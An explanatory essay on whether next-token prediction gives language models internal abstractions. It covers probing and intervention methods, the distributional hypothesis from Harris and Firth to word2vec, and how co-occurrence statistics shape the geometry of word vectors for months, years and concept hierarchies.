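# Does next-token prediction give language models internal abstractions? The distributional argument and the evidence

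## Next-token prediction and what would count as an internal abstraction

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around one, which developers first train on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text from the text so far. People disagree about what a model must represent internally to do this well. It might represent the things the text is about, even the position on a chessboard when the text is only a list of moves, or it might rely only on which words tend to follow which. Part of the disagreement is empirical, and researchers can investigate it by examining trained models. The rest is about what they would have to find to conclude that a model has internal abstractions.

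### Tokens, context and prediction loss

Before the model processes any text, a fixed procedure splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rare ones. The tokens up to a given point are the context. For each context, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. These probabilities add up to one and form the predicted distribution.

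Predicting one token sounds like a small job, but the predictions add up to whole documents. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the probability of a sequence as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would therefore assign the correct probability to every possible document. The equation does not constrain how the model computes these probabilities.

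Training needs a score for how far off the model is. That score is the prediction loss, which statisticians call cross-entropy:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and a lower loss is better. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token given probability 1 has a loss of zero, a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. Most software uses natural logarithms instead, which multiplies all the figures by about 0.69.

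Take the sentence "Paris is in France", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gave these probabilities, which are invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

| Context | Next token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Paris | 1/1024 | 10 |
| Paris | is | 1/4 | 2 |
| Paris is | in | 1/8 | 3 |
| Paris is in | France | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 16 bits over four tokens, so the loss is 4 bits per token. Suppose a worse model matches this one on the first three tokens but assigns "France" a probability of only 1/4096. That token contributes 12 bits, so the worse model's loss is 6.75 bits per token. Facts about the world make some continuations more likely than others, so a model that captures those facts has a lower loss.

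The better model could have got "France" in at least two ways, and the loss doesn't distinguish them. It could have stored the string "Paris is in" together with what usually follows. Or it could have an internal state for the location of Paris, which would also help with "The Louvre is a museum in" and with the same sentence in Portuguese. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a program that could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. They argue that it would be odd to credit the table with a model of the game, so their criteria for a "world model" concern a network's internals and not its accuracy.

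### From context to activations

A language model's neural network first turns each token in the context into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a basic kind of layer, which multiplies the incoming vector by a table of weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, most commonly replacing negative numbers with zero. The layers of modern language models also have an attention step, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A final step converts the last vector into the predicted distribution. The vectors computed along the way are called the model's activations.

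The weights start out random. During training, the software runs the model on a batch of text, computes the loss, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have lowered the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with more text. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the context. Nobody specifies what any activation should stand for. If an activation comes to stand for something, it does so because that lowered the loss or as a side effect.

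A network large enough to memorise its training examples may still have learned something general instead, so size alone doesn't show which it has done. Freeborn recounts experiments from 2017 in which networks with millions of parameters fitted completely random labels without error, and the same kind of network still did well on new examples when the labels had real structure.

All of this describes pretraining. Developers then train deployed systems further, on examples of instructions with good responses and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better outputs. An abstraction found in a finished chat assistant may therefore have come from either stage. The question here is what next-token prediction does, so the best evidence comes from models trained only to predict text.

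### What a probe can establish

A latent variable is something that affects a text but isn't written in it. For example, when a text gives only the moves of a chess game, the position on the board is a latent variable. An internal abstraction is an internal state that represents a latent variable or a general category, affects the output, and works across many surface forms. Each part of this definition requires different evidence, and the later parts require more.

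Grammar gives a homely example. After "The old keys" English wants "are" and not "is", because the subject is plural. To find out whether a model has a state for this, a researcher collects the activations just before the verb in thousands of sentences, labels each one singular or plural, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. Such a classifier is a probe. The simplest sort computes

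$$\hat{y}=g(Wh+b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $g$ turns the result into a prediction, and the researcher fits only $W$ and $b$. The model's own weights stay as they were. If the probe does well on sentences it was not fitted to, the property can be read out of the activations. This is the **probe test**.

A probe's raw score means little by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise the answer for each word, in which case its score reflects the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang address this by giving each word an arbitrary label, training the same probe on those labels, and subtracting the resulting score from the score on the real task. Li and colleagues also check the input, because if an equally simple probe can read the property from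 the raw data, finding it in the activations is no evidence that the network has learned anything.

Even if a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with a simple task. A network receives two strings of letters, each beginning with *a* or *b*, and has to decide whether they begin with the same letter. For example, "b" and "ba" match, but "b" and "acb" do not. They inserted the letter *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so its presence was irrelevant to the answer. A probe on the network's vectors could still distinguish strings with a *c* from strings without one at well above chance.

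The network probably compresses each string into one vector that keeps a trace of everything in the string, because nothing in training removes harmless information. The probe did worse as the experimenters shrank the vectors, which fits this explanation. Li and colleagues describe the problem more generally. Suppose the activations have two parts and the later layers use only one of them. The other part could contain a perfect copy of the chessboard that passes any probe test but doesn't affect any prediction.

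This network was a classifier, and the worry changes a little for a model trained on next-token prediction. Almost any property of a text helps to predict some token somewhere, so fewer properties are pure noise. But a readable property may help with a different prediction from the one the researcher has in mind.

### Changing the activations

In the **intervention test**, a researcher changes an internal state to find out whether the model uses it. The researcher shifts the activation from "plural subject" towards "singular subject", changes as little else as possible, and runs the remaining layers. If the model uses that state, probability should shift from "are" to "is".

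According to Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues did something close to this in 2018, when they used a probe to correct a language model's activations for the number of the subject. The correction hardly changed the model's predictions on general text, but it improved them on sentences built to test agreement. Such an improvement is good evidence because a clumsy edit can easily make a model worse but will rarely make it better at one particular thing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) goes further and interprets such an improvement as a sign that the model had misrepresented the property before the correction.

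Other interventions have given less support to probes. Elazar and colleagues, also in Belinkov's review, erased properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that removing an easily read property could have little effect on the model's performance. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations down into thousands of separate directions, or features, and ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they moved the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random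 features flipped 1%. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was trained further on instructions after pretraining, so the result is evidence about probes but provides little evidence about pretraining.

A case that does belong to pretraining is the "sentiment neuron", which Li and colleagues use as their worked example. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found one number inside it that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Then they set that number by hand. Fixed at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and fixed at one, it wrote positive ones. Nobody had given it a label for sentiment. (A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction; Li and colleagues regard its results as unclear.)

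Interventions can be unreliable too. An edit can leave some of the property behind or damage other information, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats both as problems to measure before trusting the result. A state can also pass an intervention test but fail a readout test. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that adding a vector to the activations can make a model perform a task even where the model's own output step, applied early, cannot decode the task from them. A trained probe might still succeed in such cases, but a failed readout is weak evidence that the information is absent.

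One can also compute which small changes to an activation would alter the prediction loss most, a method that falls between reading activations and changing them. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this sensitivity lies along the directions that a probe reads, compared with random directions and with a probe for a nonsense task. They followed 12 properties, from word frequency to types of noun, through the pretraining of two small open Pythia models. In the larger model, the concept-specific share was positive in 59% of measurements during the first 32 training steps and in 90% from step 64 onwards. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in what a probe could read for 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other. This connects the loss to the concepts more closely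 than a probe score can, but it measures only sensitivity to small changes and doesn't show that the output would change in the right way.

### Leaving familiar ground

A model can use a state that a probe can read, even if that state doesn't track the property we think it does. Suppose the model tracks the number of the most recent noun instead of the subject's number. The two usually match in short sentences, so a probe for "plural subject" scores well and an intervention switches "are" to "is" as expected. They differ in "The keys to the cabinet by the door of the shed", where the last three nouns are singular but the verb must be plural. Tracking the nearest noun is a shortcut, meaning a rule that predicts well on the training data without following the domain's general rule. The **out-of-distribution test** checks whether the state still tracks the intended property and guides the output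 correctly on inputs unlike the training data, chosen so that the general rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers.

The check has to cover every step from text to internal state to output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, applies it only to the readout. Researchers change the instruction, for example to "pick up the blue bowl", and test whether the existing probe tracks the change without retraining. This rules out some shortcuts in the probe but doesn't show whether the model acts on the signal.

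States that pass the intervention test may be more likely to hold up elsewhere. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a model's internals to predict whether its answers would be correct on tasks that included symbol manipulation and recalling facts. On unfamiliar inputs, predictions based on features with a causal role did better than predictions that ignored causal role. However, this result is about predicting errors, and a state can have a causal role within only one domain. Li and colleagues call this a local world model and suspect that it is the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If they are right, asking whether a model has an abstraction will often require specifying the inputs.

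### Three positions

One position is that prediction forces abstraction because, past some level of accuracy, the most efficient way to lower the loss further is to represent what the text is about. It builds on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that expressions used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Another position is that text alone cannot give meaning, because a system trained only on words has nothing to connect them to. The third is that training yields shortcuts, a large stock of word statistics and narrow rules that together look like general knowledge until the inputs change. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue against a strong version of this view, on which a language model is in effect a vast count of which words follow which.

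Critics of language models often make both of the last two claims, but the claim about text alone concerns meaning, while the claim about shortcuts concerns structure. Someone could accept that a model trained on chess moves contains an exact, working copy of the board and still deny that its tokens *mean* bishops and squares. Someone else could think that meaning is just patterns of use, so that text carries all the meaning there is, and still expect a network trained on that text to learn shortcuts. Freeborn similarly distinguishes whether a model understands language from whether that gives it any understanding of the world, and thinks that conflating the two has confused the debate. Probes, interventions and tests on unfamiliar inputs give direct evidence about structure. How much they show about meaning depends on what one takes meaning to be.

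## The distributional hypothesis, from linguistics to word vectors

The view that prediction forces abstraction starts from an idea in linguistics much older than language models. In the mid-twentieth century, some linguists tried to describe languages without referring to meaning, using only where words and sounds occur relative to one another. These patterns turned out to carry a lot of information about meaning. Computer scientists later turned the idea into arithmetic on word counts, and for simple models researchers can now derive the shape of what a model learns from those counts.

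### Harris and Firth

Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of a linguistic element as "the sum of all its environments". An element can be a sound, a word or a meaningful part of a word. Its environment in an utterance consists of the other elements around it and their positions. In "the old keys are rusty", the environment of "keys" is "the old … are rusty". The distribution of "keys" is all the frames like this one in which English speakers use it. Harris claimed that a linguist could describe a language completely through distribution, without referring to its history or to meaning.

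Harris thought the linguist should group elements with similar distributions into classes and then state which classes occur with which, because this takes fewer and simpler statements than listing the frames. If the statements about the most inclusive classes come first, the linguist can stop at any point and have a usable approximation, which the remaining statements would only correct in detail. He thought the rules for classes could be exact, but that the occurrence of one particular word next to another could only be described by a probability based on how often the two occur together.

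Harris also asked whether this structure exists in the language or in its speakers. He thought it exists in the language because the relations hold in the data. Whether it exists in speakers is a separate empirical question that needs other evidence, such as association tests or newly coined words. For example, someone who knows "periodic", "periodicity" and "analytic" can come up with "analyticity". But he pointed out that this shows only that the speaker had the habit of forming words this way when coining the word, and may not have had it before. Similarly, finding a regularity in a model's training text does not establish that the model has an internal abstraction for it.

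Harris presumed in 1951 that any two morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) with different meanings also differ somewhere in distribution, as quoted in Lenci (2008), *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*. Near-synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor", by contrast, can replace each other in most contexts. But Harris denied that form and meaning match one to one. Borrowings, forgotten metaphors and accidents of sound change can leave a single word with several unrelated meanings, and a person keeps acquiring new meanings while their language stays much the same. He expected a closer match in connected discourse, above all in mathematical proofs.

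The best-known slogan for the idea comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Textbooks usually cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, read both closely and found that their theories of meaning differ in many ways. Harris's theory covers only relations between linguistic forms, while Firth's also includes the wider setting in which people speak. A model trained only on text has access to the relations between forms, but only to as much of the setting as writers happen to mention.

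### Weak and strong readings

Lenci formulates the modern distributional hypothesis as the claim that the semantic similarity of two expressions is a function of the similarity of the linguistic contexts in which they can appear. He notes that this could describe a mere correlation or a causal relation, and that the choice between them matters a great deal.

On the weak reading of the distributional hypothesis, a word's meaning is correlated with the contexts it appears in. People use "oculist" and "eye-doctor" to talk about the same things, so the two words turn up in similar sentences. On this reading, meaning explains distribution, so distribution is useful evidence about meaning. Linguists who think that concepts come from perception and action can accept this.

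The strong reading has two versions. In the causal version, contexts produce meaning, at least in that they shape what someone knows about a word. The psychologists Miller and Charles took this view in 1991, describing a person's representation of a word as an abstraction from the contexts in which they had met it. In the other version, a word's distribution constitutes its meaning. Sahlgren (2008) argues that, given the assumptions of the distributional approach, distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning. The philosopher David Lewis would have disagreed, since he held that a semantics has to deal with the conditions under which sentences are true. Bender and Koller's more recent objection, that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, is also aimed at this version.

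For a language model trained only on text, the causal version is almost trivially true. The model has no other source of information about its words, so anything its vectors capture about meaning must have come from distribution. How much they capture is an open question. The case for internal abstractions needs only the weak reading: if similarity of meaning is reflected in the contexts where words appear, a model can use those contexts to predict text better. The constitutive version matters for deciding whether what the model learns deserves to be called meaning.

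### Turning contexts into vectors

In 1997 Landauer and Dumais applied the hypothesis in a method called latent semantic analysis, which ignores word order. They used about 4.6 million words of encyclopedia text to build a table with a row for each word and a column for each article. Each entry reflected how often the word occurred in the article. They then compressed the table, reducing each word's row from tens of thousands of numbers to a vector of about 300.

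The vectors were tested on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. For each question, the program picked the option whose vector was closest in direction to the given word's vector. It got 64.4% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions.

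The compression mattered, because the program did much worse with far more or far fewer than 300 numbers per word. An author who writes "oculist" has little reason to write "eye-doctor" in the same article, so the two synonyms may hardly ever occur together, but both tend to occur with words such as "lens" and "retina". With fewer numbers than columns, the method can't store each row separately, so words with similar rows end up with similar vectors.

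The word2vec method, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns its vectors by training instead. A program moves a window along the text, turning the vectors of words that occur together in the window slightly towards each other and pushing the vectors of randomly chosen pairs apart. In effect, this trains each word's vector to predict the words around it, which is a simpler task related to next-token prediction. Word2vec became famous for analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

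### From counts to geometry

Word2vec is simple enough for mathematicians to work out what it learns. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words drawn from the text is the pair $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the probabilities of the two words separately. If the words occurred independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the two:

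$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

It is zero for a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance would have it, positive for pairs that occur together more often, and negative for pairs that avoid each other. One awkward feature is that a pair which never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, therefore use a normalised version:

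$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This always lies between −2 and 2. Near chance it is almost the same as PMI, and it puts pairs in the same order:

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI (natural log) | $M^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| never | −∞ | −2 |
| half | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| equal | 0 | 0 |
| twice | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 times | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 1.96 |

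The values for all pairs of words form a square table, the matrix $M^\star$. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec, given enough numbers per word, fits a matrix of PMI values. Karkada and colleagues build on a later result, according to which training word2vec comes close to solving

$$\min_W\;\lVert WW^\top-M^\star\rVert^2$$

where each row of $W$ is the vector of one word. In other words, training looks for vectors such that multiplying any two of them together, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives the $M^\star$ value for that pair of words. This sum is the dot product of the two vectors.

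The best solution comes from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. An eigenvector here is a pattern that assigns one number to each word, such that multiplying the pattern by the matrix only stretches it. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the amount of stretching, and it measures how much of the matrix the pattern accounts for. If $\phi_{i\mu}$ is the number that pattern $\mu$ assigns to word $i$, then the word's coordinate number $\mu$ is

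$$w_{i\mu}=\phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}$$

With only $d$ coordinates per word, the best vectors keep the $d$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues and drop the rest. (The real matrix also has negative eigenvalues, which the equation above cannot fit, so the match is looser in practice.)

Four words are enough to see what this does. Suppose that "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each have similarity 1 to themselves, 0.5 to their sibling and 0.2 to the other two words. These numbers are invented, and the matrix is

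$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.2\\0.5&1&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&1&0.5\\0.2&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

It has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing, all together | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | plants from animals | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | flower from tree | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | bird from fish | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

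We scale each pattern to length one and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. This gives the vectors (0.69, 0.52, 0.5, 0) for "flower" and (0.69, 0.52, −0.5, 0) for "tree". Their dot product is 0.5, as it should be. The vector for "bird" is (0.69, −0.52, 0, 0.5), and its dot product with "flower" is 0.2.

If each word is limited to two numbers, the method keeps only the first two patterns, so "flower" and "tree" both become (0.69, 0.52), while "bird" and "fish" both become (0.69, −0.52). These vectors no longer distinguish "flower" from "tree", but they still separate plants from animals. The second coordinate works as a label for a general category, although neither "plant" nor "animal" is among the four words and nobody supplied any labels.

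The order of the patterns doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If siblings have similarity $a$ and the other pairs $b$, the plant–animal pattern has eigenvalue $1+a-2b$ and the finer patterns have $1-a$. The broad category comes first whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, so siblings only have to occur together more often than non-siblings. This is close to what Harris wanted from a grammar, which would describe the most inclusive classes first and give a usable approximation wherever one stopped.

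### Months in a circle, years along a curve

Researchers had noticed that language models' vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and that their vectors for years lie along a curve. Karkada and colleagues derive both shapes from co-occurrence. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. "March" and "April" should then occur together as often, relative to chance, as "September" and "October". They call this translation symmetry, because shifting every month by one leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged.

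The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. If a shift doesn't change the matrix, its eigenvectors must come in sets that a shift only mixes among themselves, and a sine and a cosine of the same frequency form such a set. The slowest pair completes one cycle a year. Month number $m$ gets the two coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\;\sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

multiplied by a common factor, which puts the months on a circle at intervals of 30 degrees.

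Faster waves are also present but smaller. On Wikipedia, the similarity of two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. For this case, the size of the wave with $n$ cycles a year is proportional to

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the similarity fades, in units of half a year. If $\sigma$ is 1, the wave with two cycles has about 27% of the variance of the wave with one. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle, while a third direction bends it into the shape of a saddle.

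Years don't wrap around, so the first and last years in the range have neighbours on only one side. As a result, the waves no longer fit a whole number of cycles, and the curve stays open. The faster waves add ripples to it. The curve for Wikipedia also has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles deal with those years that the symmetry partly breaks.

Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on vectors for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, built from 2.72 billion words of text. They also compared the predictions with activations in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google language model with about two billion parameters, after prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The circle and the curve appear in both the word vectors and Gemma's activations. For US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on map distance also gives patterns like those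 in the word vectors and in Gemma.

However, some patterns in the language model's activations have nothing to do with time or geography. The model processes years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 have similar activations. Its strongest pattern for states separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left this pattern out of the comparison.

The same paper shows that a linear probe can recover a year from simple word vectors, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding higher-frequency waves makes the estimate more accurate. The maps and timelines that probes recover from large models might therefore come from pair counts alone.

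In their most interesting experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence of how the months relate to each other by setting every month–month entry in the matrix to zero, its chance value. They describe this as deleting every sentence in which two months co-occur, though they changed the matrix and not the text. They then computed vectors with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors even came close to the original entries that had been erased.

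How can the vectors restore something that is missing from the matrix? Many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" goes with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" the other way round. Suppose that the time of year $t$ affects how likely each word is, and that word $i$ is most likely around its own season $t_i$. If two words are independent of each other once we know the time of year, then averaging over the year gives

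$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\left[1+K(t_i-t_j)\right]$$

where $K$ is largest for words with the same season. The time of year is a latent variable here, and it leaves its mark on every pair of seasonal words at once. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of such words, whereas the experiment altered only the 144 entries for pairs of months. With enough seasonal words, the strongest patterns hardly move.

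This depends on the compression. Each vector has only 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, too few to store the zeros as an exception to the general seasonal pattern. With one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, the vectors could reproduce the altered matrix in full, including the zeros.

Two follow-up tests support the explanation. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. Actually deleting sentences would have been a somewhat different test, because it would also remove some of the evidence from words like "ski". In a 2020 study of analogies, Chiang and colleagues did delete sentences, and analogies such as the one with "king" and "queen" still worked.

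### Predicting a family tree of concepts

The four-word example is a small version of a theory that Nava and Wyart (2026) present in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They wanted to explain how word vectors encode the relation between a general concept and its kinds, such as the chain that leads from "owl" up through "bird" and "animal" to "organism". They took these relations from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words, and measured the distance between two words by counting the steps between them in WordNet's tree.

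The theory has two main assumptions. The first is that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on their distance in the tree. Real counts vary around the average for each distance, but the derivation ignores this variation. The second is that the resulting $M^\star$ values are positive and fall with distance. The main proofs also require a regular tree, with two branches at every fork and all branches the same length.

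Given these assumptions, each eigenvector either assigns the same number to all words at the same level of the tree or contrasts the two branches below a single fork. Nava and Wyart prove that the strongest pattern is of the first kind and has the same sign everywhere, like (1, 1, 1, 1) in the example, and that the leading contrast at a higher fork has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast at a lower one. The vectors therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

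On Wikipedia, the average $M^\star$ value falls off roughly as

$$f(\text{distance})=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,\times\,\text{distance}}$$

so each step along the tree cuts it by about 71%. That makes it about 0.17 for siblings, which are two steps apart, and about 0.014 for "flower" and "bird", which are four steps apart in the tree that the paper uses as its example.

To test the theory, they needed words with a clear place in the tree. They started with 17,566 nouns that appear in WordNet and in their counts and form a single token in Gemma 2B, an earlier relative of the model with the circle of months. A filter for ambiguous words left 11,735. From these they sampled regular trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each of the 21 root concepts that had suitable trees below them. For every tree, they compared the strongest patterns in the real vectors with the strongest patterns in the theory. Because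 patterns of equal strength can mix freely, they compared the spaces that the top $k$ patterns span:

$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert^2$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ patterns from the data, and the columns of $V_k$ are the top $k$ patterns from the theory. The score is 1 if the two sets of columns span the same space, and it averages $k/15$ for random spaces.

The match was much stronger than when the experimenters shuffled the words, both for word2vec vectors and for Gemma's unembedding vectors. Each token has its own unembedding vector, which the model uses in its final step to compute how likely that token is to come next. The result also held for most of the 144 roots that allow smaller, seven-word trees, and when they shuffled words only within each tree.

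Both papers compute the "word2vec" vectors directly from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ instead of running the training procedure. A match therefore shows that tree distance summarizes real co-occurrence well, but the claim that training would find the same vectors depends on the earlier theory. Gemma is a more independent test because it learned by predicting the next token in a different and far larger body of text.

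However, unembedding vectors are the part of a language model most like a table of word vectors. Nava and Wyart found a much weaker match, though still better than chance, in the middle-layer activations of Gemma and a small Llama model. They gave each model a bare word such as "Animal" and did not search for the best layer, so a more careful choice of input and layer might give a stronger match. So far, the evidence is stronger for the vectors of individual tokens than for the states a model computes from context.

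### What neat geometry does not show

Such a tidy arrangement need not mean that the model has special machinery for handling categories. In an earlier paper from 2025, Park and colleagues explained the geometry by its usefulness. It is easier for a model to change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal" if the vector for "bird" is the "animal" vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. They found roughly this pattern in Gemma.

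Nava and Wyart built vectors using only the formula for co-occurrence and found that the refinements were again close to right angles with the parent vectors, though not exactly. This pattern disappeared when they assigned parents at random. No network produced these vectors, so right angles alone cannot be evidence that a network has machinery for categories.

This deflationary reading seems correct that pair counts could produce the kinds of circles and trees that probes find in a model's activations. But Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function without being driven by it, and for language models this goes slightly beyond their evidence. They show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry in word vectors, but in a model trained to predict text, usefulness for prediction could still sharpen that geometry or help maintain it.

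We can also know where a structure comes from without knowing whether a model uses it. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use circular representations to work out sums such as "five months after November", and curved ones to decide where to break a line of text.

The deflationary reading also explains how the vectors get their structure, but doesn't address what they represent. Months form a circle in the co-occurrence counts because the year is a cycle and people write about skiing in winter. A vector that follows those counts tracks the time of year, even if nothing in the training process was designed to make it do so.

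### From words to whole contexts

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Because "May" is also a verb, its vector lies off the circle of months, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they computed the directions for their plot. Gemma 2 2B's representation of "May" is similarly distorted when the word appears alone. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer and the representation moves towards its place on the circle.

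Next-token prediction extends the distributional idea to this case by treating the whole context as the unit. Let $h_c$ be the last activation vector that a model computes for a context $c$, and let $u_x$ be the unembedding vector of token $x$. In the standard design, the predicted probability is

$$q(x\mid c)=\frac{e^{u_x\cdot h_c}}{\sum_y e^{u_y\cdot h_c}}$$

For a model whose predictions are accurate, taking logarithms and comparing with the overall frequency of the token gives

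$$u_x\cdot h_c=\mathrm{PMI}(x,c)+\log P(x)+\log Z_c$$

where $Z_c$ is the sum in the denominator. Apart from two terms that depend on only the token or only the context, the dot product is again a pointwise mutual information. In word2vec it relates two words, and here it relates a token to everything that came before it. This may be part of the reason why Gemma's unembedding vectors look so much like word vectors.

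Contexts can now have similar distributions, just as words can. Take three contexts with invented probabilities for the next word:

| Context | December | January | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We went skiing in | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The lake froze over in | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The beach was packed in | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first two contexts share no content words, but a model can represent both with the same state, something like "winter". Anything it learns about what follows that state then applies to both. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens but only 2,304 numbers in each activation vector, so it can't adjust every probability separately for every context.

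Two contexts that lead to exactly the same predictions must have the same final vector, except in special cases where the unembedding vectors leave some direction unused. A lookup table that assigned both contexts the same row of probabilities would also meet this requirement, so the shared vector alone doesn't show that the network has formed an abstraction. Whether the earlier layers share anything depends on how the network computes its predictions.

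Two contexts can also share a likely next word but differ in what comes later. "Anna put the key in her" and "Anna put the letter in her" may both continue with "pocket", but the text will differ again when Anna takes the object out. A model can merge two contexts without making its predictions worse only if every possible continuation is equally probable after both. Otherwise it has to keep the difference in the current vector or in earlier vectors that its attention steps can still reach.

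The most important difference from word vectors is that a language model has to compute the vector for a new context from its parts. A program can count a word's neighbours because nearly every word in a large vocabulary occurs thousands of times, whereas most contexts longer than a few words occur once or never. The distributional hypothesis implies that contexts with similar continuations should have similar vectors, but it doesn't explain how a network could identify those contexts.

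### Where pair counts run out

Pair counts lack some of the information a model needs for that computation. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, and "dog" is just as far from "man" in both. $M^\star$ is symmetric by construction, so it can't record which one bit the other. The fact that "dog" and "bit" often occur together helps a model predict the topic of a text, but not combine words into a claim about who did what.

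Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, so later learning may well build on pair statistics. Like Nava and Wyart, they limit their proofs to word vectors and leave the use of context as an open problem.

The gap is widest where a text describes something that changes. Imagine short texts about a lamp that starts off. Each text has two steps, each of which is "flip" or "wait" with equal probability, and ends with the state of the lamp:

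| First step | Second step | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| flip | flip | off |
| flip | wait | on |
| wait | flip | on |
| wait | wait | off |

Across the four texts, "flip" occurs twice with "on" and twice with "off", and so does "wait", so every PMI between a step and the last word is zero. Counts that record the position of each step don't help either, because if you know only the first step or only the second, the lamp is still equally likely to end up on or off.

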